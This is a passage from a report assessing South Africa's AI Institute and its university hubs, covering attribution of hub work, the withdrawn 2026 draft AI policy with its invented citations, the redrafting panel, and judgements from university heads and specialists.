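Kurien was still the hub's acting director when he took part in a World Bank consultation at the University of Pretoria from 18 to 21 March 2026. The bank was gathering views for its *World Development Report 2026*, on AI for development. The agenda covered jobs and productivity, the use of AI in health, education and social security, and whether developing countries were prepared to regulate AI. iAfrica (2026) describes Kurien as representing TUT, so the university deserves at least as much credit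 as the institute. He was one of many contributors, so his effect on the report would be hard to isolate.

The institute has also had some contact with industry. The South African AI Association, an industry body, planned its official launch in July 2023 in partnership with TUT, MyPressportal reported. In 2024 the association worked with the department to host an "AIISA Hub" at AI Expo Africa, a trade show in Johannesburg, according to AI Expo Africa's *South African AI Association Enters 3rd Year After Busy 2024*. This was presumably an exhibition space rather than a fifth hub. No deals or projects from it have been found.

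### Work that belongs to the host universities

The universities that host the hubs do a lot of AI work of their own, which could easily be mistaken for the institute's. A reasonable rule is to count an activity as a hub's only if a source names the hub as an organiser, author or provider. This may leave out some work that a hub supported without being named, but otherwise almost everything the universities do in AI would count.

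UJ's compulsory AI course is the easiest to misattribute to the institute, because Marwala announced it at the institute's launch. He presented it as a measure the university would take for all its students, as htxt's *Universities government launch artificial intelligence institute* (2022) shows. UJ also trains students in AI and data science with Vodacom and Amazon Web Services through its Centre for Applied Data Science, according to Communications Africa's *Vodacom, UJ and AWS strengthen Africa’s AI talent pipeline*. No link between that programme and the hub has been found.

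The Central University of Technology (CUT) has a similar programme that teaches coding, programming and AI with Samsung. The university's *34 CUT students empowered to shape the future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme as a partnership between Samsung and CUT, so the 34 students are not evidence of progress towards the hub's target of 10,000.

The hub's work is hardest to separate from its host's at the military academy, because DAIRU is part of Stellenbosch University's Centre for Military Studies. Stellenbosch University's *Centre for Military Studies (CEMIS)* credits the centre with an annual conference on counter-terrorism and technology, run with a Hungarian university. In April 2025 the journal Scientia Militaria invited papers for a special issue on military AI, to appear in the first half of 2026. One of the issue's two editors, Piet Bester of the academy, had given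 a keynote at DAIRU's symposium five months earlier. But the call for papers, *Military Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2025), does not mention DAIRU, so the issue counts as the host's work.

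## Has the institute delivered, according to those who have judged it?

A limited search found no audit, parliamentary finding, departmental review or academic study of the institute's results. The search did not cover the Auditor-General's reports or the records of parliamentary committees, so an assessment may exist there. The early critics, Ngcobo, Steyn and Michalsons, all wrote before the launch and were judging a plan rather than results. The later judgements are brief and come from the department that co-founded the institute, the head of a university that hosts a hub, and two AI specialists who were writing about the country as a whole.

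### The department's call for a review

The closest thing to an official verdict is a short proposal in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, published for public comment on 10 April 2026. Under the heading "Master AI Institute", the department proposed to review the institute's mandate and ensure it was "sufficiently funded and capacitated". The institute would then lead the spread of AI skills, entrepreneurship, applied research and innovation in South Africa and the rest of the continent. It would build on the existing hubs and be available online and throughout the country.

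This suggests that officials were not satisfied with the institute, since they would have had little reason to ask for enough money and capacity if they thought it already had both. But the proposal does not prove that the institute had failed, or even that it was short of money. The department gave no figures for the institute's budget, staff or results, and did not explain what was wrong with the mandate. A review could also widen the mandate. The department had its own interest in the matter, since it would need to justify any new funding.

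The minister, Malatsi, had been more positive in the department's annual report for 2024/25, where he praised the institute as operational. The report and the proposal could both be right, because an institute can be operational and still be too small for its job.

The drafters do not seem to have studied the institute closely. They misnamed it the "Artificial Institute of South Africa", and in the introduction to the same chapter they wrote of "instituting a master institute", as if it did not exist yet. In a later chapter they listed the hubs at UJ, TUT, CUT and Stellenbosch as examples of hubs the country would create, although all four had opened by May 2024. They expected these hubs to help farming, healthcare, finance and defence, but gave no example of anything the hubs had done.

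The second half of the proposal was to build capacity in "creative AI, big data analytics, blockchain, and cybersecurity". This matches, almost word for word, the description of the institute in the long version of the commission's report, which the founders appear to have set aside. Adding these fields would give the hubs considerably more to do, and the department did not estimate the cost.

### Where the institute would fit

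The draft also has a list of seven organisations with defined roles in South African AI, and the institute is not on it. The list is mainly about regulation, which could explain the omission. But it also covers research and industry, and several of the roles are close to what the founders wanted the institute to do. The department proposed a number of new centres and hubs as well, with further overlaps:

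| Task of the institute | Others with a similar task in the draft |
|---|---|
| Applied research | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), new AI research centres |
| Turning research into products | Technology Innovation Agency, new centres of excellence co-funded by industry |
| Helping small businesses | Technology Innovation Agency, new AI accelerators |
| Training the public | community AI centres, education hubs, mobile training centres |
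| Hubs for particular sectors | regional "AI factories", sectoral innovation hubs |

The department did not divide the work between these bodies. It asked academic and research institutions to cooperate and avoid duplication, but did not specify how. A company that wanted help with an AI product could have gone to the institute, the Technology Innovation Agency, a centre of excellence or an accelerator.

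A separate list has seven new bodies, mostly for regulation. They include a National AI Commission to coordinate policy, an AI Ethics Board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson, and a National AI Safety Institute, which would work with similar bodies abroad on the science of AI safety and write guidelines. AIISA is not on the list, unsurprisingly, since it already exists. But its founders had asked it to work on ethical and legal questions, and the new bodies would probably take over much of that work.

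The department had planned to start designing the new institutions and to secure money for them in 2026/27, and to put the remaining measures into effect in 2027/28. The proposal on the institute has no budget, deadline or target of its own, although the department wrote in the conclusion that every sector should have measurable targets, a responsible institution and "a linked budget".

### The withdrawal of the draft

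The draft lasted 16 days. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April 2026, after the news outlet News24 discovered that several of its academic sources did not exist. He said the failure was more than a technical issue and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

Cabinet then approved the withdrawal, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported on 5 June. Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, who had launched the institute in 2022 and had since moved to the Presidency, announced the decision. A gazette notice of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). By then the original deadline for public comments had passed.

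The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament's communications committee in May that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. The department had suspended two officials while it investigated. ITWeb reported that committee members were unhappy with the briefing because they thought it dealt with remedies and skipped over what had gone wrong. They also worried that the two officials might be scapegoats. This is the closest thing to parliamentary scrutiny of the institute that was found, but the briefing was about the policy, and ITWeb's account does not mention the institute.

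The department cited no source for its proposal on the institute, so the invented sources do not directly discredit it, but the lack of a source is also its main weakness as evidence. The proposal records what the department was thinking in April 2026 and no longer has any official standing.

### Who is rewriting the policy?

In May, Malatsi appointed an expert panel to review the draft. Its chair, Benjamin Rosman, directs the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. The six other members include Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI and data science institute at the University of Pretoria, and Jabu Mtsweni, who heads a cybersecurity centre at the CSIR. All seven are unpaid for this work.

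The panel advises the minister, and a team in the department redrafts the policy, according to *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The panel can say which positions the department should revise, expand or remove, and it has to give reasons. It also recommends real sources to replace the invented ones and gives a final opinion on the new draft.

So the panel could recommend changing or dropping the proposal on the institute. But its job is to assess the policy, and its published tasks don't require it to examine what the hubs have done. Several members run AI research centres of their own, so the panel could be well placed to comment on the hubs. Those members also have a possible conflict of interest, because their centres could compete with AIISA for public money. Mzekandaba lists none of the panel's members under a university that hosts a hub.

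The timetable has already slipped. In May the department planned to submit the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, and hoped to finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that by September Malatsi was promising only that the draft would reach Cabinet by the end of March. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, confirmed in late October that public comment would come only after that. If the department allows 60 days for comments again, a final policy is unlikely before the middle of 2027.

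The public will not see the redrafted AI policy until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that in November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. It is therefore not publicly known whether the new draft keeps the proposal on the institute.

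The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which could in principle give the institute the legal basis it seems to lack. Whitehead (2026) covered the same meeting in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

### What a host has said

Tinyiko Maluleke, TUT's vice-chancellor, has spoken about the institute at least twice, in very different tones. When TUT opened its own hub in March 2023, he called the institute "by far the most strategic" of the commission's eight recommendations and said it had the greatest potential for economic impact, ITWeb reported. He was making a prediction on the day his university joined the project, so his remarks are not evidence of how the institute has performed.

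Maluleke made the second remark about two and a half years later, at the Future of Work Dialogue in Pretoria, an annual event run by another TUT institute. He most likely spoke on 1 October 2025, since ITWeb had announced that he would open the first day of the two-day event. He discussed several of the commission's recommendations, including the AI institute, investment in people, and changes to policy and legislation. He said there had been progress, but that all of them had "yet to be fully implemented, if at all", according to Ujamaa Live's *SA must get to grips with AI to progress with 4IR*.

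Maluleke was talking about the whole national strategy, not just the institute. His "if at all" cannot literally apply to the institute, which had a hub at his own university. He had publicly described that hub's work seven months earlier. Mkize, writing for the university, gave a milder account of the speech, in which Maluleke found it commendable that the country had a strategy but said it was not being fully implemented.

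Even so, the remark is informative because Maluleke, who knew the institute from the inside and had promoted it as the commission's best idea, still did not present it in 2025 as a recommendation that the country had completed. He may have been thinking of the missing hubs or the money, but the reports do not include his reasons. As the head of a host university, he would also benefit if the government did more.

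### What outside specialists have said

*Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) is a case study of South Africa published by the International Science Council, a global association of scientific organisations. It lists the founding of the institute among the ways the country has embraced AI, alongside CAIR (the science department's research network) and a plan to train 500,000 people in digital skills.

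This is praise for setting up the institute, and Chiwewe and Marivate reported no results from it. Their one-sentence description is also slightly inaccurate. They wrote that the institute was established in 2022 at four universities, but only UJ's hub opened that year, and the fourth hub is at a military academy. They described CAIR's research fields and cited its website, but cited no source for the institute.

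Their section on next steps recommended continued support for "institutions like the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research" and for the Deep Learning Indaba, the African AI network, but did not mention AIISA. They may have thought CAIR was more important for research, which would fit the founders' plan to leave basic research to the universities. The omission is weak evidence, since "institutions like" could include AIISA. Marivate's university also belongs to CAIR, and Chiwewe worked at the CSIR. Marivate has since joined Rosman's panel.

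The institute can have had little effect on the national AI figures in the case study. Yearly venture capital for AI reached $213 million in 2021, before the institute existed. The number of AI courses at universities and colleges rose from two in 2017 to 54 in 2023, and research publications on AI rose from 262 in 2000 to 4,000 in 2023, but both counts end about a year after the institute's launch. Because AI in South Africa was already growing quickly without it, a later rise in the same figures would not be good evidence that the hubs had worked.

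### How much patience does the institute deserve?

The institute's defenders can point out that it turned four in November 2026 and that its military hub is only two and a half years old. Research can take longer than that to become a product, and any effect on jobs or growth would take longer still.

They can also point to the four hubs that opened in the first 17 months, a real expansion, though slower than Ntshavheni promised. The military hub opened just 15 days after Mzekandaba reported that it was in development. However, no further hub has appeared since, so the expansion seems to have stalled.

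Another reasonable excuse is that the hubs have never had a final national AI policy to work under. Chiwewe and Marivate saw the lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy as an overriding challenge for the country. This could well have made it harder for the hubs to choose priorities or get other departments to work with them. But neither this nor their age would have stopped them from publishing basic figures on their work.

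The institute's best defence may be that it has had little money. The department's call for sufficient funding suggests this, and if so, a few courses and a study might be a fair return. To judge that, an evaluator would need to know how much the department and the hosts have spent on the institute.
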